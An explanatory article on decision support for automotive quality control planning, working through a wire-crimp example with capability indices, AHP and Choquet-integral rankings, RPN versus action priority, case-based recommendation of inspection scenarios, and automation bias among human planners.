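# When Decision Support for Industrial Quality Planning Should Recommend and When People Should Decide

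## What a quality plan decides and how software can help

In quality planning, a manufacturer decides which features of a product to inspect, how often and by what method, and what to do when a check fails. Carmakers and their suppliers record these decisions in a document called the control plan. Decision support software can rank the options on criteria such as risk, cost and time, using judgements that a person enters, or it can recommend what worked in a similar past case. Recommendations save effort and pass on experience, but people sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones. Companies therefore need to know when a recommendation improves the final choice and when a person should decide without one.

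One example is the crimp height of a wire terminal in an airbag harness, the set of wires that connects an airbag to its control unit. Each wire ends in a metal terminal, which a press folds around the bare strands, and the crimp height is the height of the folded metal. If it is too high, the terminal grips loosely and the electrical contact may fail, and if it is too low, the press has probably crushed or cut some strands. Oukhay, Zaraté and Ben Romdhane (2020), in *Intelligent Decision Support System for Updating Control Plans*, used crimp height at a maker of airbag wires to demonstrate a system that offers both kinds of help. The dimensions, costs and counts below for the crimp are illustrative.

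### What the document contains and who approves it

IATF 16949, the car industry's quality management standard, sets the minimum content of a control plan. *How to Develop a Control Plan According to IATF 16949* (2017), a summary by the training firm Advisera, sorts this content into five groups: general data, product control, process control, methods and a reaction plan. For the crimp, the product entry is the height and its tolerance, and the process entry is the press setting that produces it. The method entry covers the gauge, the number of wires to measure and the interval between checks. The reaction plan describes what to do after a bad reading.

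A control scenario is a possible way of checking the feature, such as measuring every crimp or five in every thousand. The planner is the person who chooses or approves the scenario.

Suppliers write these plans using a manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade association. Until 2024, when AIAG made it a separate book, the manual was part of the group's guide to advanced product quality planning (APQP) and mostly explained how to fill in the form. Mimms and Hazel, in *APQP 3rd Edition and Control Plan 1st Edition*, trace the separation partly to a list of frequent weak points that Ford, General Motors and Stellantis jointly compiled.

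One of those weak points was the frequency of checks. According to AIAG's *(CP) Control Plan*, any frequency short of full inspection must now depend on production volume and support containment, the isolation of suspect parts. If an operator checks the crimp after every 1,000 wires and finds a bad one, the plant knows the fault began somewhere in the last 1,000 and can set those aside. An hourly check gives no fixed number because the press may run faster on some days. The reaction plan must also cover stopping the process and bringing it back under control, and must identify the person responsible or refer to a detailed instruction.

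A team from several departments writes the plan, but the customer sometimes has to approve a revision. For example, SMP Automotive's *Ford Motor Company Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025) passes Ford's rules on to the parts maker's own suppliers. It requires a control plan for every Ford part and approval from SMP or Ford for revisions to inspection frequencies. So if a planner accepts a program's recommendation to move from full inspection to sampling, the change may still need the customer's approval.

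Some scenarios may not be open to the planner. Ford marks certain features as critical because they can affect safe driving or compliance with regulations, and an airbag crimp is an obvious candidate. For a critical feature, the supplier needs controls that prevent the shipment of any bad part. Statistical monitoring of the product is not enough unless the supplier also controls the process continuously. Occasional measurement of crimp height would therefore need to be combined with another control, perhaps a force sensor that monitors every stroke of the press. A ranking by cost and time would put sampling alone first unless somebody had already excluded it.

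### When the plan must change

IATF 16949 requires the supplier to review the plan after shipping nonconforming product, after a customer complaint and the corrective action that follows, after any change that affects the product or process, and at a set interval based on risk. Problems and changes therefore prompt a review at once, while a process that has gradually improved may have to wait for the next scheduled one. Oukhay and colleagues wanted to close this gap. They argue that control plans tend to be static, and that checks should become lighter once a process is stable and heavier when it deteriorates. AIAG now requires new products to start with a "Safe Launch" period of additional checks, which typically lasts until 90 days have passed without a problem at the customer or in the additional checks.

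As of December 2026, the first edition of IATF 16949, from 2016, is still in force. IATF (2026), the task force responsible for the standard, announced in July that it was drafting a second edition and planned to publish it in mid-2027. IATF 16949 builds on ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and ISO (2026) launched a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September. The transition periods for the two standards will end together.

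AIAG's control plan manual is still in its first edition as a separate book. General Motors has required it since 1 September 2024, according to AIAG, and Ford since 31 December 2024, according to IATF (2024). AIAG's *APQP 3rd Edition and Control Plan 1st Edition FAQ's* states that suppliers do not have to rewrite older plans to match. As a result, the past plans that software learns from may well contain practices that the manual now discourages.

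### What inspection costs and what it saves

*A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) breaks the planning problem into seven questions. The planner must decide, among other things, whether to inspect a feature after a given production stage, whether to check every item or a sample, and whether a bad item goes to rework, repair, replacement or scrap. Inspecting straight after the press catches a bad crimp before anyone builds it into a harness. But inspecting after every stage takes staff, equipment and space, and it interrupts the flow of work. A single inspection at the end is cheaper, but a fault from the first stage may then force the plant to repeat all the later ones.

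Suppose measuring one crimp costs €0.10, and a bad crimp costs €100 in sorting and replacement if it leaves the plant. Measuring every crimp pays for itself when more than 1 in 1,000 is bad, because 0.001 × €100 = €0.10. This assumes the inspector never errs. Real inspectors reject some good items (a type I error) and pass some bad ones (a type II error). Rezaei-Malek and colleagues call the assumption of error-free inspection unrealistic, although a considerable number of the models they reviewed make it. If the inspector misses one bad crimp in five, the break-even point rises to 1.25 in 1,000. This calculation does not cover a crimp that fails in a crash, which is a good reason to have separate rules for critical features.

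To use such a sum the planner needs to know how many bad crimps the press is likely to make. Capability indices give a rough answer by comparing the width of the tolerance with the spread of the process. With USL and LSL as the upper and lower tolerance limits and σ as the standard deviation of the process:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = min(USL − mean, mean − LSL) / 3σ

If the tolerance is 1.45 to 1.55 mm, the mean crimp height is 1.52 mm and the standard deviation is 0.01 mm, then Cp = 0.10 / 0.06 = 1.67. The mean is 0.03 mm below the upper limit and 0.07 mm above the lower one, so Cpk = 0.03 / 0.03 = 1.00. The spread is narrow enough for the tolerance, but the mean crimp height is too high.

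If the heights follow a normal distribution, about 1,350 crimps in a million will exceed the upper limit. That is just above both break-even points, so full inspection is barely worth its cost. Resetting the press to a mean of 1.50 mm would raise Cpk to 1.67, and fewer than one crimp in a million would fall outside the tolerance. Full inspection would then cost more than it saves. Adjusting the press was the best response to the original numbers, but it isn't an option when the decision is only which inspection scheme to use.

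Reporting the indices to two decimals also overstates their precision. With a sample of 30 crimps, a measured Cpk of 1.00 has a 95% margin of error of nearly 0.3. Ford's threshold for ongoing production is a Ppk of 1.33. Ppk is a related index that uses the overall variation of the process instead of the short-term variation used in Cpk.

Nonconformity rates measure actual failures. The internal rate is the share of products that the plant finds to be nonconforming, and the external rate is the share that the customer finds. If a plant makes 50,000 crimps in a month, finds 60 bad ones and hears of 3 more from the customer, the rates are 0.12% and 0.006%. Both rates depend on how thoroughly the plant and the customer inspect. If the plant goes from measuring every crimp to measuring one in a hundred, the internal rate, as a share of all production, drops to about a hundredth of what it was,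 even though the press makes the same crimps. The external rate rises later, once the customer has found the rest. Oukhay and colleagues describe a quality situation by Cp, Cpk and these two rates. Two plants with the same four values may therefore have quite different processes if one inspects more than the other.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) identifies what can go wrong and how bad it would be, which the four numbers leave out. The team lists each possible failure with its cause and effect, and rates its severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For the crimp, one line might list "crimp too high" as the failure, a badly set press as the cause and an intermittent airbag connection as the effect. Mimms and Hazel call the control plan the "operational expression of the FMEA", so each serious failure in the analysis should lead to a check in the plan.

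Ford also requires engineers and operators to test the analysis on the installed equipment by trying to make bad parts and defeat the error-proofing. Suppliers must keep a "foundation" FMEA for each type of process that includes lessons from earlier problems. The foundation FMEA is a starting point for analyzing a new part and does not replace that analysis.

### Two kinds of help

Multi-criteria decision making methods rank options on several conflicting criteria. The planner scores each control scenario on criteria such as risk, cost and time, and judges how much each criterion matters. The program combines these judgements into a ranking. This approach needs no historical data, so it works for a new product, and it requires the planner to spell out the reasons for the choice. However, it takes time and does little to guard against errors in the planner's judgements. Oukhay and colleagues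 provide it as the manual mode of their system.

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by reusing the solution to a similar old one. The program stores past quality situations and the control scenario the plant used in each. For a new situation, it finds the closest match and recommends the same scenario. This is quick and can draw on experience the planner lacks, but it depends on the library containing a close match and recording the features that matter. Capability indices alone may not be enough, because a crimp on thick copper wire and one on thin aluminium wire can have identical indices. This is the automatic mode in the 2020 system, a slightly misleading name because the planner still has to accept or reject the recommendation.

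### Automation bias and who decides

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence. One result is the commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, a planner might accept the program's recommendation of sampling for the crimp, based on a past case, despite a message that morning about split terminals from a new supplier. The other result is the omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, nobody might check a worn crimping tool because no warning appeared. Much of the research on these errors concerns pilots and doctors, so applying it to quality planners relies partly on analogy.

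People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. A planner who remembers one bad recommendation may keep measuring every crimp for a year after the press has become stable. This mistake is harder to notice because customers rarely complain about too much inspection. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and the acceptance rate alone cannot measure it. A planner who accepts 95 out of 100 recommendations may have rejected the only five bad ones, or may have rejected five at random.

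The room for each error depends on how the person and the machine divide the work. A planner who decides alone has no advice to follow uncritically, but nothing checks the planner's own blind spots and habits. The manual mode is close to this, because the program only does arithmetic on the planner's judgements.

A system can instead act as a critic. The planner proposes a scenario first, and the program responds only if it finds evidence against it, such as a past case in which the same scenario let bad crimps through. The planner therefore thinks about the problem before seeing any advice. However, the planner may mistake the lack of a response for approval, which can lead to omission errors.

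In the automatic mode, the system instead recommends first and the person then approves. This takes the least effort of any arrangement that keeps a person involved, but it also carries the greatest risk of commission errors, because the planner may see the recommendation before thinking about the problem.

Finally, the system can decide by itself, for example by switching the crimp to full inspection after a bad reading and back to sampling after a long run of good ones. A planner then can't accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one, so the quality of each decision depends on the rule and its data. Where a customer must approve changes to inspection frequency, as at Ford, the supplier would presumably need approval for the switching rule before using it.

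## Choosing inspections by hand on several criteria

In the system that Oukhay and colleagues demonstrated on airbag wires, the planner chooses by hand when the library of past cases has nothing close enough to the current one, or when the planner rejects the program's recommendation. A new library may be empty, in which case planners make all the first plans by hand. Their choices become the cases that the program later recommends.

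Oukhay, Ben Mahmoud and Ben Romdhane described the method in a 2017 paper. It ranks control scenarios on three criteria: cost, time, and risk priority number (the product of the three FMEA ratings). The planner first compares the scenarios using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which turns pairwise judgements into scores. The program then combines the scores with a Choquet integral, a formula that allows criteria to overlap. Oukhay and colleagues added this second step because they thought an earlier inspection model by other researchers could lead to poor choices by treating its criteria as independent.

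For the crimp height, the planner entered the capability indices and nonconformity rates and evaluated the scenarios. "Sampling control by measure (simple plan)", in which the operator measures a sample of crimps, ranked first. The planner agreed, and sampling went into use. This shows a planner can run the calculation on a real feature. But the 2020 paper doesn't report how many bad crimps went undetected afterwards, or what the planner would have chosen without the program, so it can't show that the choice was good.

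The planner is also supposed to set targets for the indices and rates and check after a trial period whether they have been met. If the results are poor, the planner adjusts the pairwise comparisons and tries again. This assumes that the comparisons were at fault. A worn crimping tool would also raise the nonconformity rate, and the planner might then change sound comparisons because of an unrelated problem.

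### From pairwise judgements to weights

Thomas Saaty introduced AHP in the 1970s. The planner compares two items at a time, judging how many times more important or preferable one is than the other on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The items can be criteria or scenarios, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

Suppose a planner judges risk to be 3 times as important as cost and 5 times as important as time, and cost to be twice as important as time. These three judgements fill the upper half of a matrix, and their reciprocals fill the lower half:

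| | Risk | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Time | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of this matrix. If C is the matrix and w the list of weights, they satisfy

Cw = λmax w

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. A program can find w by starting with equal weights, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling the result to add up to 1, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. Here the weights come to 0.648 for risk, 0.230 for cost and 0.122 for time.

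The three judgements don't quite fit together. If risk is 3 times as important as cost, and cost is twice as important as time, then risk should be 6 times as important as time, but the planner said 5. When the judgements fit perfectly, λmax equals the number of items, n. Otherwise it is larger, and the consistency index measures the excess:

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

In this example λmax is 3.004, so the index is 0.002. Dividing it by 0.58, the average index of randomly filled three-item matrices, gives a consistency ratio of 0.003, which is below the usual limit of 0.10. If the planner had judged time to be twice as important as cost and left the other two judgements unchanged, the ratio would have been 0.14 and the planner would have had to reconsider the judgements.

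The check is useful because the number of comparisons grows quickly. With four scenarios, the planner makes six comparisons on each criterion, or 18 in all, and may well make a mistake. However, the check only tests whether the judgements agree with each other. Someone who has never seen a split terminal could rate risk far too low and still get a perfect ratio.

### When cost and time overlap

AHP normally multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results. This can count the same advantage twice. For example, measuring every crimp costs more than measuring a sample, largely because it takes longer, so a weighted sum penalizes full measurement once for the operator's time and again for their wages.

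With the Choquet integral, every combination of criteria has its own weight, called a capacity. This is the value of a scenario that is perfect on those criteria and has the worst possible score on the others. The capacities below are invented:

| Criteria | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Risk | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.35 |
| Time | 0.30 |
| Cost and time | 0.45 |
| Risk and cost | 0.85 |
| Risk and time | 0.80 |
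| All three | 1.00 |

Cost and time overlap, so their joint capacity is 0.45, less than the 0.65 sum of their separate capacities. Risk doesn't overlap with either, so the capacity of risk and cost, or of risk and time, is the sum of the two separate capacities. A pair's capacity can also exceed the sum if doing well on both criteria is worth more than doing well on each separately.

Now take two invented scenarios, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Plan X measures every crimp and scores 0.9 on risk, 0.3 on cost and 0.3 on time. Plan Y measures a sample and scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The calculation starts at zero and climbs through a plan's scores from the lowest to the highest, multiplying each step by the capacity of the criteria that reach that level. Plan X reaches 0.3 on all three criteria and then climbs another 0.6 on risk alone. Plan Y reaches 0.4 on all three and then climbs another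 0.4 on cost and time:

X = 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60

Y = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.58

For a weighted sum, the planner could scale the three single capacities to add up to 1, which gives weights of 0.43, 0.30 and 0.26. Plan X then scores 0.56 and plan Y 0.63. So the same scores lead to full measurement under one formula and sampling under the other.

The Choquet result is fragile, though. If the capacity of cost and time together is 0.50 instead of 0.45, the plans tie at 0.60, and few planners could say which value is right. A simpler correction, a weighted sum with Shapley values as weights, would also have worked here. Shapley values average what each criterion adds to the possible combinations of the others. They are about 0.52, 0.27 and 0.22, and give plan X 0.61 and plan Y 0.59, the same order as the Choquet integral. The extra capacities matter more if the options include one such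 as an automatic camera that is expensive but takes no time. Cost and time then no longer rise and fall together, and no single set of reduced weights suits every option.

Someone also has to set the capacities, and n criteria require 2ⁿ − 2 of them, or 6 for three criteria and 62 for six. *On the Choquet multiple criteria preference aggregation model* describes an attempt to set them with three experts, who compared five projects for an abandoned quarry in northern Italy on six criteria. The researchers reduced the work by allowing only two pairs of criteria to interact. They still had to make some assumptions they couldn't verify, because the experts had limited time and might tire of the questions.

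The quarry experts also had to turn verbal ratings into numbers. They laid out cards marked from "very bad" to "very good" and put blank cards between them to show how large the gaps were. On a scale from 0 to 1, "rather bad" came to about 0.33 for one expert, 0.39 for another and 0.28 for the third. Differences this large would be enough to change the order of plans X and Y. The researchers concluded that robust results are hard to reach with the Choquet integral when the analysis accounts for this arbitrariness.

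Three criteria are much easier to handle than six, but the scores still need a common scale. The formula sorts a plan's scores across criteria, so 0.8 on cost has to mean the same degree of satisfaction as 0.8 on time. AHP doesn't guarantee this, because it only scores scenarios relative to each other on one criterion at a time.

The Tunisian group nevertheless kept the formula in *Towards a new knowledge-based framework for integrated quality control planning* (Oukhay, Badreddine and Ben Romdhane, 2021), which uses it to help choose which features to control. In that paper, the overlapping items are customer requirements.

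### When an extra option changes the winner

An AHP ranking can also change when the planner adds an option that should make no difference, a problem known as rank reversal. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace the systematic study of rank reversal to work by Belton and Gear in the 1980s.

Suppose risk and cost count equally, and measuring every crimp is 4 times as good as sampling for risk but only one-fifth as good for cost. In one version of AHP, the distributive mode, the scores on each criterion are shares that add up to 1. Measuring every crimp gets 0.80 on risk and 0.17 on cost, an average of 0.48. Sampling gets 0.20 and 0.83, an average of 0.52, so it ranks first.

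The planner now adds a second sampling plan, which takes six wires at a time instead of five and is otherwise just as good as the first. The shares of full measurement fall to 0.67 and 0.09, an average of 0.38. Each sampling plan gets 0.17 and 0.45, an average of 0.31, so full measurement ranks first because the two sampling plans divide their shares between them. Using a Choquet integral for the final step wouldn't prevent this if its inputs were the same shares.

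One of two replies that Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) give in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* is to use the ideal mode, which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. Sampling then leads by 0.625 to 0.60, with or without the second sampling plan. If a new option beats the previous best on a criterion, it gets a score above 1, and the existing options keep their order.

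Their other reply is that the reversal is sometimes right. A woman in a hat shop slightly prefers one hat to another, but when the assistant finds a second copy of her favourite, she buys the other hat because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one. A plant, however, gains nothing from having an unusual sampling plan, so the ideal mode is the better choice for control plans. Merging nearly identical scenarios before comparing them also helps.

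A separate dispute concerns the eigenvector itself. *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (2019) proves that, for some matrices, raising a judgement in an option's favour can push that option below a rival it previously matched or beat. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n judgements in each row and takes the nth root, avoids this problem. According to *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026), the eigenvector is still more popular, despite strong theoretical results favouring the geometric mean.

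Saaty and colleagues object that the geometric mean ignores indirect evidence, such as what preferring A to B and B to C implies about A and C. They argue that only the eigenvector properly accounts for this evidence when judgements are inconsistent. The two methods always give the same weights for three items, so the dispute doesn't affect the matrix of risk, cost and time, but it can matter when a planner compares four or more scenarios.

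Mazurek and Calvo found an example in a NASA manual on designing habitats for deep space. Astronauts compared features of a planned lunar station in pairs and marked which was more important, and NASA counted "more important" as 2. Among the first six features on the list, trash removal comes third and a table fourth. If "more important" counts as 6, the same answers put the table third and trash removal fourth. With the geometric mean, the two tie whatever number "more important" counts as.

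The swap happens between 3 and 4. The consistency ratio is already above the usual limit of 0.10 at 3, and it is about 0.6 at 6, so anyone who applied the limit would have sent the judgements back before seeing the new order. The limit doesn't rule out every reversal.

A team from several departments writes the control plan, and combining its members' judgements creates a further difficulty. Csató (2017), in *Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited*, analyzes cases in which every member's judgements put the same option first, but another option comes first once the program combines their comparisons. Saaty and colleagues see no reason why a method that also uses the strength of each judgement should have to keep the unanimous first choice. But if quality, production and purchasing all favour sampling and the combined ranking puts full measurement first, the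 team should at least see the individual rankings before it signs the plan.

### The risk priority number and its replacement

The risk criterion relies on ordinal ratings, which rank failures without measuring the distance between them, and neither formula can correct this weakness. Severity, occurrence and detection are each rated from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, and the three ratings are multiplied to give a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" from a technical perspective, partly for this reason.

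Multiplication also produces odd results. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) points out that 88% of the range is empty and that the highest value after 1,000 is 900. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the product if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 if both are 1.

Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of two failures that both have an RPN of 240. The first is rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the second is rated 3, 8 and 10. The plant will catch most instances of the first failure, but those that escape can kill the customer. The second will often reach the customer and cause a minor annoyance. The older rules did require attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

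In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, replaced the risk priority number with "Action Priority" tables in their joint FMEA handbook. AIAG (2019) announced the change, and *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2023), an overview by VDA's quality centre, VDA QMC, also lists it. The team still rates severity, occurrence and detection, but then looks up the combination in a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN) Scores?*, the team must find a suitable action or improve the controls when the priority is high, and should do so when it is medium. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an American FMEA standard, also introduced the new method.

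The 2017 control plan method therefore predates the handbook, but the doubts about RPN were already well known. SAE International had played down the use of RPN thresholds in its 2009 edition. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) preferred a code that sorts failures by severity, then by occurrence and then by detection. Wheeler called all RPN values "nonsense" in the discussion below the article. A reader later objected that the code ranks a failure rated 8, 1 and 1 above one rated 7, 9 and 9, although the second may well be the greater risk.

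RPN also remains in use because it is a number. In *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making*, Komatina, Marinković and colleagues (2025) studied a maker of leather car upholstery in Serbia whose team had identified 27 possible sewing failures, 16 of them with a high or medium action priority. At least one medium-priority failure had a higher RPN than a high-priority one, because the action priority tables give more weight to severity. The researchers used action priority to select the 16 failures, then decided which to tackle first by combining RPN with cost-effectiveness, time and the effect on production.

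This matters less for choosing a control scenario than for choosing which failures to work on. Inspection changes how likely the plant is to detect a high crimp, but not how dangerous the crimp is or how often the press makes one. Suppose the severity is 9 and the occurrence 3, and the detection rating is 3 for full measurement and 6 for sampling. The RPNs are 81 and 162, in the same order as the detection ratings. Because both scenarios address the same failure, comparing them can't rank a minor annoyance above a failure that could kill a customer.

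The size of the gap is still arbitrary. The second number is twice the first only because somebody labelled two levels of detection 3 and 6. If the planner takes this to mean that full measurement is twice as good on risk, that arbitrary ratio enters the AHP matrix. Action priority doesn't solve this, because it has only three levels and both scenarios may get the same one. It would be better to estimate how many bad crimps each scenario lets through. If full measurement misses 1 in 5 and sampling misses 4 in 5, sampling actually lets through four times as many.

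### How manual the manual mode is

The planner chooses the scenarios to compare and makes every judgement about them, but a formula ranks them. With four scenarios and three criteria, the planner enters 18 comparisons and 6 capacities. Nobody can see in advance what ranking these 24 numbers will produce, so the result may surprise even the person who entered them. A planner who expected full measurement to rank first may then accept sampling because the program put it first, much as another planner might accept a recommendation from a past case.

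The result can also look more objective than it is. *Control Sequence Ranking for Critical System Based on Health of Equipment Thanks to Choquet Integral* proposes such a ranking for industrial plant operators, partly because two experts may choose different operating sequences. It describes the information behind the ranking as "objective and concise". But people still define the criteria and decision rules in a ranking like this, and others might have defined them differently.

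In the 2020 system, a planner who disagrees with the result repeats the evaluations, and can keep doing so until the preferred scenario wins. The calculation then adds only an appearance of rigour. Keeping the first set of judgements on file would make such repeated attempts easier to spot, especially if the planner had to give a reason for each change.

Planners could guard against deferring too much to the program by writing down their own choice, and the reason for it, before they see its ranking. The program could also show the smallest change that would put another scenario first. In the example of plans X and Y, a planner who saw only 0.60 and 0.58 might accept full measurement without further thought. If the planner also saw that changing a single capacity by 0.05 would produce a tie, they would have good reason to look at the crimps again.

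## Recommending inspections from similar past cases

A planner who has just entered 18 comparisons and 6 capacities for one crimp may not want to repeat this for the next. In the automatic mode of the 2020 system, the planner enters only four numbers about the current quality situation, and the program searches past cases for a scenario worth recommending.

### How the program finds a case

The usual reference for case-based reasoning, *Case-Based Reasoning* by Aamodt and Plaza (1994), divides the method into four steps. The program retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises the solution if necessary and retains the new case for later use.

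In the version by Oukhay and colleagues, a source case (a stored case that the program can reuse) describes one operation and one product feature. It contains Cp, Cpk, the internal and external nonconformity rates, and the control scenario. The target case is the new situation, which has the same four numbers but no scenario yet. The program adds up the absolute differences between the two:

d = |Cpₜ − Cpₛ| + |Cpkₜ − Cpkₛ| + |NCRₜ − NCRₛ| + |ENCRₜ − ENCRₛ|

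Here t marks the target case and s the source case, and NCR and ENCR are the internal and external rates. The planner sets a similarity threshold, and the program picks the nearest source case whose distance is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.20 and two source cases at distances of 0.12 and 0.17, the program recommends the scenario from the case at 0.12. If the nearest case is at 0.25, the program makes no recommendation and the planner has to use the manual mode.

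The planner can open the details of the source case before deciding. In a demonstration, the researchers added some cases to the library and entered a new target case. The program found a match and recommended a scenario labelled S3, whereas the earlier manual choice for crimp height was S2, sampling by measurement. The retrieval therefore works as designed, but this is little evidence of how often a real library would contain a match, because the researchers added the cases for the demonstration.

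The program copies the old scenario unchanged. A planner who likes the recommendation but wants to measure ten crimps instead of five can only reject it and start again by hand. This is unfortunate because Dutta, Wierenga and Dalebout (1997), in *Case-Based Reasoning Systems*, describe people as fairly good at adapting old solutions and identify adaptation as the weak point of many programs. The nearest case may also be hard to adapt, for example because it relies on a force sensor that the current press doesn't have. *Reutilization of diagnostic cases by adaptation of knowledge*, which deals with faults in a pallet transfer system, therefore measures how adaptable each retrieved case is as well as how similar.

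Dutta and colleagues call a system "conventional" if the person only accepts or rejects a finished solution. They expect such systems to work best when the problem is well structured and there is little uncertainty, but say this needs more empirical research. Crimp height might meet these conditions on a press that has run the same wire for years, but probably not with a new aluminium wire.

### Why units matter

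The distance formula adds capability indices to percentages, so the result depends on how the planner writes the percentages. Take a target case and two source cases with equal external rates:

| | Cp | Cpk | Internal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 2% |
| Case A | 1.40 | 1.20 | 2% |
| Case B | 1.33 | 1.10 | 6% |

Case A differs from the target by 0.07 on Cp and 0.10 on Cpk, a distance of 0.17. Case B differs only on the internal rate. If the library stores rates as fractions, its distance is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, and case B is nearer. If the library stores them in percentage points, its distance is 6 − 2 = 4, and case A is nearer.

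The choice of case could decide how much the plant inspects. Case A comes from a slightly better process than the target, so its plan may include too little inspection. Case B comes from a process with three times the internal rate, so its plan may include more than necessary.

The external rate is even more sensitive to the choice of unit. If customers find bad crimps at a rate of 0.06% in one case and 0.006% in another, the difference adds only 0.00054 to the distance when the rates are expressed as fractions, less than a change of 0.001 in Cpk would add. In parts per million, a common unit for customer complaints in the car industry, the same difference adds 540 and outweighs everything else.

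One remedy is to divide each difference by that measure's range in the library. If Cp varies by 0.70 across the stored cases, Cpk by 1.00 and the internal rate by 8 percentage points, case A's distance is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and case B's is 4/8 = 0.50. Case A is then nearer, whatever the units. But if someone adds a case with an internal rate of 50%, the range becomes 50 points and case B's distance falls to 0.08. Case B is now nearer, so the recommendation changes. This resembles rank reversal in AHP. Fixed divisors chosen by an engineer avoid this problem.

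Choosing a divisor sets a weight. Cases A and B tie if one percentage point of bad crimps counts as much as 0.0425 on a capability index. If a point counts for more, case A is nearer. A planner can at least discuss this weight with colleagues, which is harder when it is set implicitly by the choice between fractions and percentages.

Cp and Cpk also overlap, much as cost and time do in the manual mode. If the spread of a centred process narrows and Cp rises from 1.33 to 1.67, Cpk rises by the same amount, so the formula counts the change twice. The library could instead store Cp and the difference Cp − Cpk. This difference stays at zero for a centred process, so the formula would count a change in spread only once.

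Rescaling doesn't help with measurement error, which for a Cpk based on 30 crimps can exceed the distance between the target and case A. It also ignores whether the source process is better or worse than the target. If the target has a Cpk of 1.10, source cases with 1.00 and 1.20 are equally distant, but the plan from the 1.20 process is riskier to copy because it may depend on precision that the target press lacks. A safer formula would give more weight to a difference when the source process is the better one. Oukhay and colleagues say they want to improve the similarity calculation next.

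### What the four numbers leave out

A more basic problem is that neither the program nor a planner can determine from the four numbers what is causing the defects in the target case above. With a Cpk of 1.10 and normally distributed heights, only about 0.05% of crimps would fall outside the tolerance, but the plant is finding 2%. Most of the bad crimps must come from something that the capability measurements missed, such as a bad batch of terminals or an occasional jam. Case B has the same indices and a rate of 6%, perhaps for a completely different reason, and a plan that caught jams could be useless against bad terminals.

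The library could also record the wire material, the age of the tool and the main cause of past failures. Much of this information is already in FMEA worksheets as text that language models can search. However, *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) warns that general similarity of language doesn't capture differences between manufacturing systems or the order of process steps. For example, "loose terminal" might mean a bad crimp at one station and a terminal not fully pushed into its connector at another, and these should be checked differently. The paper proposes combining language models with a graph of FMEA knowledge that takes account of the process. This method is meant to find the causes of faults, so it would improve retrieval but not replace the step of choosing an inspection.

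Extra details also make close matches rarer. Case-based reasoning is appealing partly because it can work with little data, which is why Vychuzhanin and Vychuzhanin consider it relevant to failures in ship power plants. If a plant divided 40 stored cases by four wire materials and three tool ages, each group would average about three cases.

### What happens after the trial period

A trial period follows both automatic and manual choices, and the case goes into the library if the results meet the planner's targets. If an automatic choice fails, Oukhay and colleagues conclude that the source case wasn't similar enough and that the planner should adjust the threshold, presumably downwards, rather than the AHP judgements.

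Lowering the threshold is often the wrong fix. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the failed recommendation came from a case at a distance of 0.05. Excluding that case would require lowering the threshold to 0.05, which would also exclude every useful match between 0.05 and 0.20. If the source case was about copper wire and the target was about aluminium, but all four numbers were the same, the distance would be zero and no positive threshold would exclude the source case.

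*Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), which is about advising students, mentions two other repairs, changing the weights of the features or changing the index that organizes the cases. An index that kept copper and aluminium apart would prevent this mistake without changing the other matches. The paper also describes checks a program can make before anyone uses an old solution, such as looking at the outcomes of earlier cases or consulting rules about well-known problems.

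The 2020 system would have trouble checking earlier outcomes because its cases consist of a problem and a solution. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) defines a case as a problem, a solution and a result, and Dutta and colleagues also list the outcome as a standard part. Only satisfactory cases enter the 2020 library, so if planners try sampling in ten similar situations and it fails in seven, the library will contain three cases of sampling and no record of the failures. If all ten results were recorded, the program could report that sampling met its targets three times out of ten.

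### When a success is misleading

Even the three successes may not be real. The two problems below are deduced from the 2020 paper's revision rule rather than observed in a plant, and the paper doesn't discuss them.

The first arises because the internal rate falls when a plant inspects less, so a lighter plan can look like a success. Suppose a press makes 50,000 crimps a month, 250 of them bad, and inspectors catch 80% of the bad crimps they measure. The target for the internal rate is 0.1% of production. If the plant measures every crimp, it finds 200 bad ones, and the rate of 0.4% misses the target. If it measures five in every thousand, it inspects 250 crimps and finds about one bad one. Before anyone sorts suspect batches, the internal rate is 0.002%, well within the target, but about 249 bad crimps leave the plant instead of 50.

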